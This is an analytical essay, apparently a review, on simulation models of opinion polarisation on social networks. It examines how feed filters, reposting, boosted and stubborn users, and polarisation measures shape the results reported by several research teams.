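Unlike the bimodality coefficient, this pair of numbers clearly separates a 95 to 5 split from an even one. L-skewness is also easier to interpret than ordinary skewness, which is 4.1 for the 95 to 5 split and grows without limit as the minority shrinks, because L-skewness always stays between −1 and 1. Hosking considers these limits an advantage for the same reason in *Some theoretical results concerning L-moments*. But L-moments don't count peaks either, and no cut-off separates one camp from two.

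Oliveira and colleagues place their starting distribution, which is roughly uniform, at about (0.16, 0.16), but Hosking's definitions put a uniform distribution at (0, 0). They mention the finite size of the network, but chance variation among 1,000 users is far too small to explain the difference. Their diagram can still show that two sets of runs end in different places, but its coordinates can't be reliably compared with the values in the table.

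### Variance and extremity

Other opinion models measure polarisation by variance, the average squared distance from the mean opinion, or by extremity, the average distance from zero. Both capture distances that the bimodality coefficient ignores, but neither detects a second peak in the distribution of opinions.

If opinions form a bell curve around zero and their standard deviation grows from 0.1 to 0.3, the variance rises ninefold, from 0.01 to 0.09, and the average extremity triples, from 0.08 to 0.24. The curve still has one peak at zero, and its bimodality coefficient stays at 1/3. A population with half its users at −0.2 and half at 0.2 has two camps, but its variance is 0.04 and its average extremity is 0.2, both lower than for the wide bell curve.

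Extremity and variance can also move in opposite directions. If every user moves to 1, extremity reaches its maximum while variance falls to zero. The bimodality coefficient is then undefined, because its formula divides by the standard deviation, which is zero. Researchers can therefore report that a feed "increases polarisation" in two models when one has produced two camps and the other has produced a wider spread of opinion, or even unanimous extremism.

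## The recommendation control: who is shown whose posts

The modellers call the recommendation rule the receiving filter. If the author's opinion is b_i and the follower's is b_j, the probability that the follower receives a post is

cos²(π|b_i − b_j|/2 + φ)

The recommendation control, φ, shifts the curve sideways, which determines the opinion distances at which posts get through the filter. The bottom row of the table gives the average over all pairs of users when opinions are spread evenly over the scale.

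| Distance between author and follower | φ = 0 | φ = π/4 | φ = 3π/8 | φ = π/2 | φ = 3π/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50% | 15% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 15% | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 0% | 50% | 85% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 100% | 85% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% | 15% | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 50% | 34% | 39% | 50% | 66% |

Raising φ lets posts pass between some users and blocks them between others. At φ = 0, posts pass between users who agree exactly and between total opponents, but not between users who are half the scale apart. At π/2, the pattern is reversed. Oliveira and colleagues call φ = 0 the most permissive of their settings and π/2 the least, while de Arruda and colleagues call π/2 the more permissive one. Which setting delivers more posts depends on how opinions are distributed. If everyone is at −1 or 1, as at the start of one of Oliveira and colleagues' experiments,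 all distances are 0 or 2, so φ = 0 delivers every post and π/2 delivers none. If opinions are spread evenly, both settings deliver exactly half of all posts.

The rows for distances 0 and 2 are identical for any φ because the squared cosine repeats after a distance of 2. The filter therefore treats perfect agreement and total opposition the same, and no value of φ produces a filter bubble in which users see only like-minded people. The closest is φ = 3π/4, which favours people fairly near the reader but still delivers half the posts by people at the opposite end of the scale.

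A smoother variant of the filter removes this limitation by halving the distance term:

cos²(π|b_i − b_j|/4 + φ)

At φ = 0, the probability now falls steadily from 100% at a distance of 0 to 50% at 1 and 0% at 2. At φ = π/2, it rises from 0% to 100%. *Modelling how social network algorithms can influence opinion polarization* (2021) is the journal version of the paper that introduced the model. In it, Ferraz de Arruda, Cardoso and colleagues interpret φ = 0 as a feed biased towards agreement and φ = π/2 as one that promotes antagonism. They argue that a platform might choose either setting to hold people's attention. The later papers use only the original filter.

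Both versions compare the two users' opinions and ignore the post's content. Suppose Ana, whose opinion is −0.9, posts an item at 0.6 to attack it. Cleo's opinion is also 0.6, but the original filter uses only the distance of 1.5 between her opinion and Ana's. Cleo never sees the item at φ = 3π/4 and always sees it at φ = π/4. The opinion-based feed in Zhao and colleagues' model also compares the reader with the author, but it ranks a pool of recent posts and selects those by the closest authors, so one post can displace another, which cannot happen in the receiving filter.

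### Testing the whole range of φ

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues tried 33 values of φ with each filter on random networks of about 1,000 users, with an average of eight mutual friendships per user. They tested these values with conflicting, aligned, uniform and mixed posting, with and without rewiring, and ran each combination 50 times.

Uniform posting without rewiring is the easiest case to understand. Posts then have no average effect on their readers, so the filter can't push opinions in any direction, but it does change how often they move. Users who receive many posts keep moving, while those who receive few stay where they are, so opinions build up in the parts of the scale where the fewest posts arrive. With opinions spread evenly, the original filter delivers this share of contacts' posts to a user at b:

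½ − sin(2φ)(1 + cos(πb))/(2π)

At φ = π/4, the share is 18% for a user at the centre and 50% for a user at either end, so opinions should collect in the centre. At 3π/4, it is 82% at the centre and still 50% at the ends, so opinions should move away from the centre. The simulations by Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues fit this well. They produced one peak for φ between 0 and π/2, two peaks between π/2 and π, and a nearly even spread close to 0 and π/2, where the sine in the formula is zero. The same calculation for the smoother filter predicts one peak between π/4 and 3π/4 and two peaks elsewhere, which the simulations also produced.

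With fixed friendships and uniform posting, the smoother filter produces two peaks when it favours agreement and one when it favours opponents. But when users could rewire their friendships, clear echo chambers appeared only if posting was uniform and φ was close to 1.5, whichever filter was used. At that value, the original filter favours people about half the scale apart and the smoother one favours opponents, so neither shows users many posts from people who agree with them.

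Rewiring probably explains the reversal. It removes links between users more than 1 apart, so people near the ends of the scale are gradually left with like-minded contacts. The filter shows them very few of those contacts' posts, so their opinions almost stop changing. Centrists can still have contacts up to 1 away, so they keep receiving posts and their opinions keep shifting until they too reach one of the ends. If this is right, these echo chambers are unusual because their members follow each other but see few of each other's posts (less than 5% for two users 0.2 apart at φ = 1.47).

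The other results with rewiring were milder:

- Conflicting posting with the original filter at φ = 0.49 gave the nearly even spread of opinions described earlier, with most users' contacts on their own side.
- Uniform posting with the original filter at φ = 2.65 gave two peaks but no echo chambers.
- Aligned posting with the original filter at φ = 1.47 gave the sharpest consensus.
- Aligned posting with the smoother filter at φ = 0 gave a looser consensus, even though users posted only what they agreed with and the feed favoured like-minded people.
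- Without any filter, no posting rule produced two peaks.

The fourth result is the study's closest test of a filter bubble. The simulated opinions ended in agreement, as one would expect when distant opinions repel each other.

Without rewiring, opinions formed two peaks more often, and some settings with conflicting posting gave much higher bimodality coefficients. Most of these populations had no echo chambers, because users kept the random friendships they started with. Small changes in φ could abruptly switch opinions between one peak and two, but only where one side was much larger than the other.

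Opinions sometimes split into two camps before reaching consensus. With conflicting posting and the smoother filter at φ = 1.473, the coefficient climbed to about 0.9 and then fell. In the run that Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues illustrate, opinions had split into two groups after a million rounds, but the users on the negative side later moved to the positive side. Stopping the simulation at a million rounds would have suggested polarisation. Such runs ended with nearly everyone close to the same extreme, either −1 or 1.

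The shape of the network usually made little difference. Grids, networks in which everyone had the same number of friends, and networks with a few very popular users all gave similar coefficients, although users on a grid formed weak echo chambers. The main exception was a network of two well-separated communities, with uniform posting, the smoother filter at φ = 1.47 and no rewiring. Of 50 runs with these same settings, 46% ended in echo chambers and the rest in consensus. Two users from different communities had a probability of only 0.00008 of being friends, which would mean about 20 friendships between two groups of 500. Each community may have settled on a side more or less independently, in which case they would end up on opposite sides about half the time.

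### Users who bypass the filter

De Arruda and colleagues gave some users priority, so that all their followers receive everything they post. The idea came from X, formerly Twitter, which had begun selling verification with benefits such as higher ranking in replies and searches. The study also included stubborn users, who never change their opinion, and ideologues, who are stubborn and also have priority.

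| Type of user | Posting rule | Does the filter apply to their posts? | Can their opinion change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Conflicting | Yes | Yes |
| Priority | Conflicting | No | Yes |
| Priority advocate | Aligned | No | Yes |
| Stubborn | Aligned | Yes | No |
| Ideologue | Aligned | No | No |

The simulations used random networks of 10,000 users with about eight followers each, and ran for 100 million rounds. Before adding any special users, de Arruda and colleagues varied φ to find one setting that polarised the population and one that produced consensus. For polarisation they used φ = 0.785, or π/4, where the bimodality coefficient was highest, averaging 0.58. For consensus they used φ = 1.473. The coefficient was lowest at π/2, but they avoided that value because results near it varied more between runs.

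Conflicting posting produced echo chambers here, whereas the earlier study had found clear ones only under uniform posting. De Arruda and colleagues attribute the difference to replacing mutual friendships with one-way follows. The two studies' results may also be closer than their wording suggests, since the earlier study's coefficient for conflicting posting at φ = 0.49 was also just above the threshold.

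The table of delivery probabilities suggests why π/4 is so polarising. At that setting the filter blocks all posts between users 0.5 apart, where the average pull is strongest, and delivers all posts between users 1.5 apart, where the average push is strongest. This can't be the whole explanation, because the filter does the opposite at 3π/4 and should favour agreement most there, but the lowest coefficient was at π/2.

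Starting from the polarised setting, de Arruda and colleagues boosted a growing share of ordinary users, so that the filter no longer removed their posts. The homophilic bimodality coefficient fell as the share grew. A boosted user's posts reach followers 0.5 away in opinion and draw them closer. Followers 1.5 away receive no more than before, because the filter was already showing them everything. Boosting every user would remove the filter, and the earlier study found a single peak without a filter when users could rewire.

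The coefficient fell faster when the boosted users followed aligned posting. This fits the earlier calculation, in which only aligned posting drew like-minded readers towards the centre. But the echo chambers disappeared only when almost 20% of users were boosted, which de Arruda and colleagues consider too many for a real platform.

Boosting had the opposite effect when the boosted users were extremists who never changed their minds. De Arruda and colleagues placed half of these users at −1 and half at 1, and measured only the opinions of normal users. Echo chambers grew stronger as the share of extremists rose, and boosted extremists strengthened them more than unboosted ones at every share tested. In a population that already had many ordinary boosted users, turning a few percent of them into extremists was enough to raise the coefficient again. Extremists have this effect because they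 stay at the ends of the scale and keep attracting users with nearby opinions, while ordinary boosted users move towards the centre with everyone else.

A small minority could also split a population that would otherwise have reached consensus. At φ = 1.473, with 500 runs for each share of extremists, the chance of echo chambers reached about one half when 2.4% of users were stubborn extremists. For ideologues, who also had a boost, the figure was 1.9%. In a network of 10,000, that is 240 extremists or 190 ideologues. Boosting made the minority more effective, but stubbornness accounted for most of the effect, since the unboosted extremists needed only 50 more members.

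De Arruda and colleagues added stubborn centrists, whose opinion is always 0, to the polarised population at φ = π/4. When the centrists were boosted, the other users moved towards a consensus around 0, though their opinions remained fairly spread out. Without the boost, the coefficient dipped below the threshold when about 0.8% of users were stubborn centrists, but the remaining users became strongly polarised when there were more centrists.

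The rules may explain how moderates have this effect. Nobody is ever more than 1 away from a centrist, so nobody can unfollow centrists under the rewiring rule, and they slowly collect followers until most normal users follow only centrists. At φ = π/4, however, the filter blocks all posts between users 0.5 apart. A follower whose opinion gets close to −0.5 or 0.5 therefore receives almost no posts and stays there, which would produce two camps. Members of both camps follow the same centrists, so the camps are not echo chambers.

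### What a platform would have to do

To apply the receiving filter, a platform would need to estimate every user's position on an issue, then use the distance between each author and follower to decide which posts to show. How it would use those distances depends on φ.

At φ = 0, it would show people their closest allies and most extreme opponents while hiding those in between. A company that wanted both approval and outrage might have a reason to do this. At φ = π/2, it would hide both allies and extreme opponents. De Arruda and colleagues offer a reason for this setting too. They suggest that people who already agree have little to gain from each other's posts, and that keeping total opponents apart avoids arguments.

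The most polarising setting, π/4, is the hardest to recognise in a real feed. A user at −0.5 would see every post from someone they follow at 1 and none from someone at 0. A feed that promotes conflict might do something similar, but this filter also delivers half the posts from people who agree with the user exactly. A user at −1 would see every post from an opponent at 0.5 but only half of those from an opponent at 1, which is hard to explain as a way of provoking people. The 3π/8 setting is similar but less selective, letting through 85% of posts at distances of both 1 and 1.5. A more familiar design, in which the chance of seeing a post falls as disagreement grows, requires the smoother filter at φ = 0.

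Real feeds also differ from the model in ways that changing φ cannot fix. According to the documentation for its published code (X, 2026), X's "For You" feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts from elsewhere on the platform, and a machine-learning model ranks them all together. In the simulation, posts reach only the author's followers, so unfollowing someone stops their posts from arriving, whereas on X they could still appear as recommendations. Ranked posts also compete for space, but posts that pass the simulated filter do not.

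Priority in the model is stronger than anything X sells, because all followers read every post and, unless they are stubborn, change their opinion in response. The 1.9% tipping point is therefore not an estimate of how many paying extremists would divide X. De Arruda and colleagues could not check their results against real priority accounts, because X had restricted researchers' access to its data.

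## New posts against reposts: the innovation probability

In the experiments on φ and on priority users, nobody could repost because every item that a user considered was new. Oliveira and colleagues added two settings so that users could also repost old items. Feed memory (α) is the number of received items that a user keeps. The innovation probability (μ) is the chance that an active user considers a new item instead of one from the feed. At μ = 0 every post is a repost, and at μ = 1 the model works exactly as it did before, with no reposts.

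### How the feed works

Suppose Ben's feed holds three items when he receives Ana's post at −0.4, which attracts him from 0.3 to 0.2.

| Place in Ben's feed | Before | After he receives −0.4 | After he reposts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Middle | −0.6 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| Bottom | 0.7 | −0.6 | −0.4 |

Ana's item goes to the top, and the item at 0.7 drops out. The next time the program picks Ben, he ignores his feed with probability μ and considers a new random item. Otherwise he considers the top item, which is now 0.6 from his opinion, so conflicting posting gives him a 35% chance of reposting it. If he reposts it, it moves to the bottom and the other two move up. If he doesn't, it stays at the top, and he may consider it again on his next turn unless another post arrives first.

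Another post usually arrives first. Between two of Ben's turns, the program picks each account he follows about once. If he follows ten accounts, and the posting rule and the recommendation rule each let half of the items through, he receives two or three posts per turn. Users always take the newest item, so they seldom reach older ones. This is probably why feed size made no significant difference below 30 items when Oliveira and colleagues fitted the model to Twitter data, in which the average user follows at least 70 accounts.

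The idea of a short feed comes from research on limited attention. *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (Weng, Flammini and colleagues, 2012) found that Twitter users don't pay attention to a wider variety of content when more variety is available. Oliveira and colleagues cite it in the 2024 preprint of their paper, along with a model by Gleeson, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2016) of how competition and memory affect what spreads.

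*Temporal profiles of avalanches on networks* describes a simple model of this type. Each user has a screen with room for one item. At each step, a random user either creates an item, with probability μ, or retweets the one on their screen. All their followers receive it, and it overwrites whatever they had. As μ approaches zero, the model approaches a critical point, where each copy of an item leads to one further copy on average before something overwrites it. Most items disappear quickly, but a few spread very far by luck. Oliveira and colleagues' model with α = 1 is close to this one, with opinions and the two filters added.

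### Two camps at μ = 0.1

The opening comparison between a network that stayed together and one that split used φ = π/2, Δ = 0.1, α = 1 and conflicting posting, with rewiring allowed. Both runs started with opinions spread evenly over the scale and lasted 100,000 rounds, or about 100 turns for each of the 1,000 users.

The two settings differed only in μ, which sets the supply of new content. At μ = 1 the network stayed together and was statistically the same at the end as at the start, but at μ = 0.1 it split into two camps that were also echo chambers.

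The result has limits. Oliveira and colleagues illustrate it with one network for each value of μ. They also set φ to π/2, the value de Arruda and colleagues had avoided because it gave less consistent results. And 100,000 rounds may be too few to show where a population will settle, since some split populations in the earlier tests of φ merged only after a million rounds.

### No new content at all

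Oliveira and colleagues also ran the model 100 times at μ = 0 and 100 times at μ = 1, for a million rounds each. They report where the runs ended with two L-moment ratios, L-skewness and L-kurtosis. The runs at μ = 1 ended around (0.65, 0.3), and those at μ = 0 ended close to (1, 1), the highest possible values.

Two equal camps at −1 and 1 would give (0, −0.25), so these coordinates don't describe an even split. Oliveira and colleagues interpret (1, 1) as opinions concentrating on a few values, and the appendix to their preprint shows an example in which the most common opinion is close to 0. Opinions gathered in the middle with only new content, split at μ = 0.1, and seem to have collapsed onto very few values with no new content, so reducing the supply of new content doesn't steadily increase polarisation.

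The collapse makes sense because at μ = 0, users can repost only the items that were in their feeds at the start, and with α = 1 there are at most 1,000 of these. An item disappears permanently when its last copy is overwritten, so the number of different items can only fall, until a few fill every feed.

The coordinates are harder to understand. The starting point of about (0.16, 0.16) doesn't fit Hosking's definitions, and the end points are puzzling too. Opinions gathered around 0 should have an L-skewness near 0, not 0.65. Because the model treats both sides of the scale alike, negative values should also be about as common as positive ones, yet both reported end points are positive.

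One possible explanation is that the L-moments describe the heights of the bars in a histogram of opinions rather than the opinions themselves. If everyone falls into one bar, the heights give exactly (1, 1), whichever opinion that bar represents. If opinions are spread evenly over only a sixth of the scale, the heights give (0.67, 0.31), which is close to the result at μ = 1. With a uniform start, the bars would differ only by chance, which could plausibly give values like (0.16, 0.16).

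This is a guess, but it affects what the result means. With a histogram of 100 bars, two equal camps that each filled a single bar would have coordinates (0.98, 0.95), so coordinates near (1, 1) would no longer rule out two camps. The evidence for a single dominant opinion would then be the example in the preprint.

### Why repeated items could divide users

Oliveira and colleagues call the innovation probability, μ, a "critical switch" between consensus and polarisation. Their runs show that changing μ changes the outcome. They argue that a low μ reduces the diversity of content, which lets entrenched narratives dominate and split the network. This explanation is an interpretation, but the model's rules suggest how it could work.

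The table shows how far one delivered item moves a reader on average when Δ = 0.1. Negative numbers are movements down the scale.

| Item received | Reader at −0.6 | Reader at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| −0.8 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| 0 | +0.04 | −0.04 |
| Average over the whole scale | 0 | 0 |

An item at 0.8 attracts the reader at 0.6 and repels the one at −0.6, so both move outwards. An item at −0.8 widens the gap between them just as much, while an item at 0 draws both inwards. These effects cancel out when readers receive items from all over the scale, but they add up when the same item keeps coming back. Five deliveries of the item at 0.8 would push the reader at −0.6 down by more than 0.2 on average.

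Posters' choices make the sample of new items uneven. But at φ = π/2, the recommendation rule delivers the same share of posts between users 0.5 apart, where new posts pull hardest, as between users 1.5 apart, where they push hardest. The pull and the push should therefore roughly balance in a population with evenly spread opinions.

Users' opinions also affect which items survive. Under conflicting posting, users at −1 and 1 always post items from either end of the scale and never post items at 0, while users at 0 always post items at 0 and never those from the ends. A population that has begun to split would therefore keep extreme items in circulation and be driven further apart, while one gathered in the middle would keep moderate items in circulation and stay there. New items interrupt both processes because they can fall anywhere on the scale. This could explain both the two camps at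 μ = 0.1 and the dominant opinion near 0 at μ = 0, but it doesn't explain why each value of μ led to its particular outcome.

Most items don't circulate enough for this to work. At μ = 0.1, users consider nine old items for every new one. If they accept both kinds equally often, the average item is posted about ten times. Each post goes to about ten followers, so the average item reaches at most about 100 of the 1,000 users. The explanation therefore depends on a few items that spread much further than average. Counting how often members of the two camps received the same items would test this directly.

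### When new posts state the author's opinion

Zhao and colleagues also studied reposting, but with a bounded-confidence model in which distant posts never repel anyone. Their 500 users follow about 15 accounts each and start with opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1. At every time step, all the users do the following:

- They read the latest posts from the accounts they follow, plus up to ten recommended posts.
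- They move part of the way towards the average of the posts within 0.45 of their own opinion, and ignore the rest.
- With a set probability, they unfollow someone whose post was outside that limit and follow the author of a recommended post inside it.
- They publish one post. With the repost probability, p, they pass on a random post from inside the limit. Otherwise, they state their current opinion.

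There are three recommendation rules. The random rule picks posts by any authors the user doesn't follow. The structure-based rule picks recent posts by the authors who share the most network neighbours with the user, as "people you may know" features do. The opinion-based rule picks recent posts by the authors whose opinions are closest to the user's.

Zhao and colleagues used the random rule as a baseline and compared the other two across 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs of each. The repost probability ranged from 0 to 0.5. Runs ended in consensus or in separate camps, but the researchers mainly wanted to know how each outcome came about. In some runs, opinions polarised while the network was still mixed. In others, the network segregated first, with users coming to follow mostly people within 0.45 of their own opinion before the population divided.

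Whether opinions polarise before the network segregates depends largely on how fast users change their opinions compared with how fast they change whom they follow. In two runs with random recommendations, users had a 2.5% chance of replacing an unwelcome account at each step. Opinions polarised first when users moved 5% of the way towards the average opinion they read, but the network segregated first when they moved only 0.5% of the way, which gave them time to rearrange their links.

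The recommendation rule also affected whether segregation or polarisation came first. When opinions and links changed at similar speeds, opinion-based recommendations made segregation more likely to come first, while structure-based ones more often led to polarisation first. In some settings where opinions changed much faster than links, the opinion-based rule had the opposite effect. Most runs that ended in consensus went through a polarised phase first, and opinion-based recommendations tended to reduce it.

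### What reposting changed

When the network segregated first, runs without reposting almost always ended in consensus, while a significant proportion of runs with reposting ended in two or more camps. Reposting made little difference when opinions polarised first.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by comparing opinions to balls rolling across a landscape, where each valley is a position that attracts nearby users. Without reposts, the valleys merge into one. Reposts make the landscape rougher. In the runs where segregation came first, reposting made the average change of opinion smaller but much more variable. Opinions in these runs move slowly, so even shallow valleys can trap them.

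Another possible explanation, more concrete and based on the rules, is that reposting can break the links that would have brought a population together. Suppose Ben, at 0.3, follows Cleo, at 0.6. If Cleo states her own opinion, it is within Ben's limit and draws him towards her. But if she reposts an item at 0.9, which is within her own limit but 0.6 from Ben's opinion, he ignores it. He may even unfollow her, although they are close enough to influence each other. Zhao and colleagues observed such conflicts over reposts. In the runs where segregation came first, reposting increased the number of account replacements by 34%, and the replacements came later in the run.

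Reposting also strengthened the link between early segregation and tight groups. Zhao and colleagues counted closed triads, in which one user follows two others and one of those two follows the other. The two kinds of run differed by 32% in their number of closed triads without reposts, and by 98% with them.

But reposting can also unite users. In one illustrated run with random recommendations and no reposts, users settled into two camps. When Zhao and colleagues set the repost probability to 0.1 and left everything else the same, occasional posts from the other camp drew the two closer until they suddenly merged. In another pair of runs, however, users formed one group without reposts and three with them.

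The way Zhao and colleagues classified the runs also presents a difficulty. They plot segregation against polarisation over time and measure the area under the curve. The area is 1 if the network is fully segregated before opinions divide, and 0 if opinions divide completely before any segregation. They count a run as "segregation first" if the area is at least 0.6.

This works for runs that end in camps. But in a run that ends in consensus, polarisation falls back almost to zero, and the published formula subtracts the area for that fall. Since the network is usually more segregated during the fall than during the rise, such a run should score close to zero or below. Yet Zhao and colleagues report many consensus runs with values above 0.6. Their software may calculate the area differently, but the formula as published doesn't reproduce the classification behind their main result on reposting.

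### Do the two models agree?

Zhao and colleagues treat a low innovation probability as equivalent to a high repost probability, and say that Oliveira and colleagues' result "powerfully corroborated" their own. In both models, more reposting can turn consensus into camps. Because the models make very different assumptions, it is less likely that this result depends on one model's particular rules. However, "new content" means something different in each model.

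| | Oliveira and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A new post | A random position, which the user may oppose | The author's current opinion |
| A repost | The item at the top of the feed, from allies or opponents | A random post within 0.45 of the user's opinion |
| Effect of a distant post | Usually repels the reader | Doesn't change the reader's opinion |
| Chance of choosing a repost | 0%, 90% and 100% in the runs above | 0% to 50% |

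In Oliveira and colleagues' model, innovation is a steady supply of material from outside the network, which can introduce positions that no user holds and stays just as varied when users begin to agree. In Zhao and colleagues' model, a new post only shows followers its author's current opinion, so new posts become more alike as users converge.

The two teams attribute the split to opposite effects of reposting on the variety of content. Oliveira and colleagues blame a loss of diversity, because reposts in their model replace new material with items already in circulation. Zhao and colleagues blame added noise, because a repost in their model can show readers a position that differs from the opinion of the person they follow. The agreement between the models supports the claim that reposting can divide a population, but it doesn't confirm either explanation. The ranges of reposting also hardly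 overlap, since Zhao and colleagues never went above 50% and Oliveira and colleagues found their two camps at 90%.

The difference matters when deciding whether to discourage reposts on a real platform. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that increasing the diversity of content or changing the incentives to repost may reduce polarisation. Their model fits better if people who repost less bring in more news and other outside material, while Zhao and colleagues' model fits better if those people write more about their own views. Zhao and colleagues recommend making reposts less visible early in a debate, when users might still reach a consensus. But once echo chambers are forming in a network that tends to segregate first, they suggest encouraging reposts alongside opinion-based recommendations, so that the population splits into several camps instead of two.

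## Two opposed communities that cannot change whom they follow

Oliveira and colleagues started the runs in the previous section with mixed opinions to test whether camps would form. They also started the model with two fully formed camps to see whether the camps would last. They call this setting an "information-limiting environment", a term that covers both echo chambers and filter bubbles.

The simulated network has two communities of 500 users. Every user starts with an opinion of 1 in one community and −1 in the other. Each user follows eight accounts on average, and only 1% of the follow links run between the communities. That is about 80 links out of 8,000, so more than 900 of the 1,000 users follow nobody on the other side. Rewiring is switched off, so these links never change. The feed holds one item, and each post a user receives moves their opinion by 0.1.

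Oliveira and colleagues tested conflicting and aligned posting with three values of the recommendation control (φ = 0, 3π/8 and π/2) and 41 values of the innovation probability (μ) from 0.1 to 0.9. They ran each combination 1,000 times, for a total of 246,000 runs. Each run lasted a million rounds, or about 1,000 turns per user, after which they calculated the bimodality coefficient.

| Posting rule | φ | μ below about 0.3 | μ from about 0.3 to 0.9 |
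|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0 | Very different results from run to run | One peak at most values |
| Aligned | 3π/8 | Very different results from run to run | One peak at most values |
| Aligned | π/2 | Two camps | Two camps |
| Conflicting | 0 | Two camps, by implication | Two camps, by implication |
| Conflicting | 3π/8 | Two camps, by implication | Two camps, by implication |
| Conflicting | π/2 | Two camps | Two camps |

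The entries marked "by implication" are less certain than the others because the paper's text gives no coefficients for them. It says that conflicting posting blocks moderate posts, and contrasts this with aligned posting, under which the population depolarises as μ rises.

### Why nothing moves at φ = π/2

Every pair of users starts either 0 or 2 apart, and the receiving filter delivers nothing at those distances when φ = π/2. No opinion changes, so every round begins from the same position, and no post is read in a million rounds.

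The innovation probability determines what users post, so it has no effect when no post arrives. All 82,000 runs at this setting should end exactly where they began, with a bimodality coefficient close to 1. Oliveira and colleagues report that the population "remains polarized" throughout, and attribute this to the limited growth of cascades. That is accurate, but the researchers started the runs with the population already split, and the filter only preserved that split.

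The frozen state also depends on every user's opinion being exactly −1 or 1. If one user started at 0.9, the filter would show that user about 2% of the posts from followed accounts at 1, and opinions could begin to shift.

The effect of μ therefore depends on the starting point. In Oliveira and colleagues' first experiment, changing μ from 1 to 0.1 turned a united network into a divided one. Here, μ has no effect, even though both experiments use φ = π/2 and conflicting posting.

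In an earlier test, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues used a network of two similar-sized communities with about 10% of links running between them. The runs started from random opinions and used conflicting posting, no rewiring and φ = 1.473, just below π/2. Many ended with two peaks close together and unequal numbers of users on the two sides of the scale. A similar feed and network thus did not reliably produce the two equal, opposed camps that survive at π/2.

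### How aligned posting brings the camps inward

At φ = 0, the filter initially delivers every post, within and between the communities. The outcome then depends on whether these posts attract or repel their readers. The table gives the percentage of new posts delivered in the first rounds that attract a reader whose opinion is 1, calculated from the published rules.

| Posting rule | Post from the reader's own community | Post from the other community |
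|---|---|---|
| Conflicting | 50% | 50% |
| Aligned | 85% | 15% |

Repulsion does not move a reader at 1, but attraction moves them to 0.9 or, in de Arruda and colleagues' published pseudocode, to the item's position if the item is less than one step away.

Under aligned posting, a user at 1 posts only items between 0 and 1, which average about 0.70. Nearly all of these items lie below the opinions of the user's followers, and most of them attract those followers. Once a community has reached 0.7, its members find items between −0.3 and 1 agreeable, and the items they post average about 0.56. Each move toward the center makes more moderate items agreeable, and these draw the community further in.

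This doesn't take long. If a whole community moved together and reposts had no effect, it would go from 1 to 0.5 once the accounts each member follows had considered about 100 new items. At μ = 0.3 and φ = 0, that is about 40 turns per user out of 1,000. The pull then weakens sharply, as the earlier calculation for two like-minded users showed.

At φ = 3π/8, the communities start more slowly because the filter delivers only 15% of posts between users who agree exactly, and less than 1% between users 0.2 or 0.3 apart in opinion. A million rounds was evidently long enough, because these runs also had a single peak from about μ = 0.3.

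More than 900 users read posts only from their own community, and those posts are enough to moderate their opinions. Contact between the communities helps only later, when they are less than 1 apart and posts across the few connecting links begin, on average, to draw readers' opinions closer.

The bimodality coefficient can miss overlapping camps, so some of the "depolarised" runs may have ended with two communities that still leaned in opposite directions. The follower network stayed divided because nobody could change whom they followed.

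Oliveira and colleagues don't explain why results varied so much at low μ. One likely reason is that few new items enter, so a community's position depends on which ones happen to spread through it. A community that keeps sharing an item at 0.9 will stay near the end of the scale, while one that picks up an item at 0.2 will move inward. The coefficient could exaggerate these differences because it ignores the distance between camps.

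### How conflicting posting holds them apart

Under conflicting posting, half of the new items that a user at 1 posts come from the negative half of the scale, and the user posts them to attack them. These items repel like-minded readers 85% of the time, so a follower who has slipped to 0.9 usually returns to 1 after reading such an item. The user's other posts come from the positive half and attract followers inward just as often. Away from the end of the scale, the two effects cancel out on average, so a community doesn't drift steadily towards the centre.

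It makes no difference which side a reader at 1 follows at the start, because readers respond only to the item, and users at −1 and 1 post exactly the same mixture of items. The mixtures are the same because each side endorses what the other attacks.

This mechanism relies on the model's high rate of repulsion. It would fail if items repelled readers half as often, as an earlier calculation showed.

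Oliveira and colleagues give a different explanation, that the conflicting posting rule blocks moderate posts by preventing their cascades from growing. But the attacking posts distinguish the two posting rules, which treat moderate items the same way at the start. Under either rule, a user at 1 has a 15% chance of posting an item at 0.25 and no chance of posting one at 0. Moderate items do better under aligned posting because users have moved towards them. The lack of moderate posts therefore partly results from the camps' survival, although it also helps them survive.

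The averages leave out random scatter, so the camps may not survive conflicting posting at φ = 0. Each post a user receives moves them by a whole step, and at μ = 0.9 a user could receive more than 3,000 new posts during a run. The average pull between allies is never more than about a third of a step, which is too weak to hold a community tightly together. Users at the end of the scale can only scatter inward. A community could spread over much of the scale without any steady drift, and the cascade results suggest that this may have happened.

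### Which items travel

A cascade is all the posts of one item by different users, and its size is the number of users who posted the item. To see what limits cascades, Oliveira and colleagues simulated the two-community network with 41 values of φ between 0 and π and five values of μ, including 0. They ran each combination 500 times and recorded the largest cascade in each run.

Lower values of μ produced larger cascades under both posting rules, because fewer items were competing for the same feeds. The 2024 preprint of the paper includes a formula from a simpler model of reposting, which implies that the average cascade can't exceed 1/μ users. That limit is ten users at μ = 0.1 and about 1.1 at μ = 0.9. It is only approximate for the paper's model because of the filters, and the largest cascades can be far bigger than the average.

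Cascades were smallest around φ = π/2, as expected from a filter that blocks posts both within and between the communities. The two posting rules gave similar patterns, but at μ = 0 the size of the largest cascade varied slightly more under conflicting posting. This may be because an item at 1 can spread in both communities under that rule, among supporters in one and critics in the other. Under aligned posting, users at −1 would never pass it on. Whether an item crosses one of the 80 connecting links depends partly on chance, which would add to the variation.

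Oliveira and colleagues then fixed μ at 0.2 and compared items by the opinion they expressed. They divided the opinion scale into 1,000 bands and found the largest cascade in each band over 100 runs.

| φ | Conflicting posting | Aligned posting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Extreme items spread less | Extreme items spread less |
| 3π/8 | Moderate items spread noticeably less | Items from the whole scale can spread, with moderate ones held back only a little |
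| π/2 | Extreme items have the advantage | Extreme items have the advantage |

An item spreads only if users are willing to post it, so these patterns also give clues about users' final opinions. At 3π/8, the shortage of moderate cascades under conflicting posting is consistent with a population whose opinions stayed near the ends of the scale.

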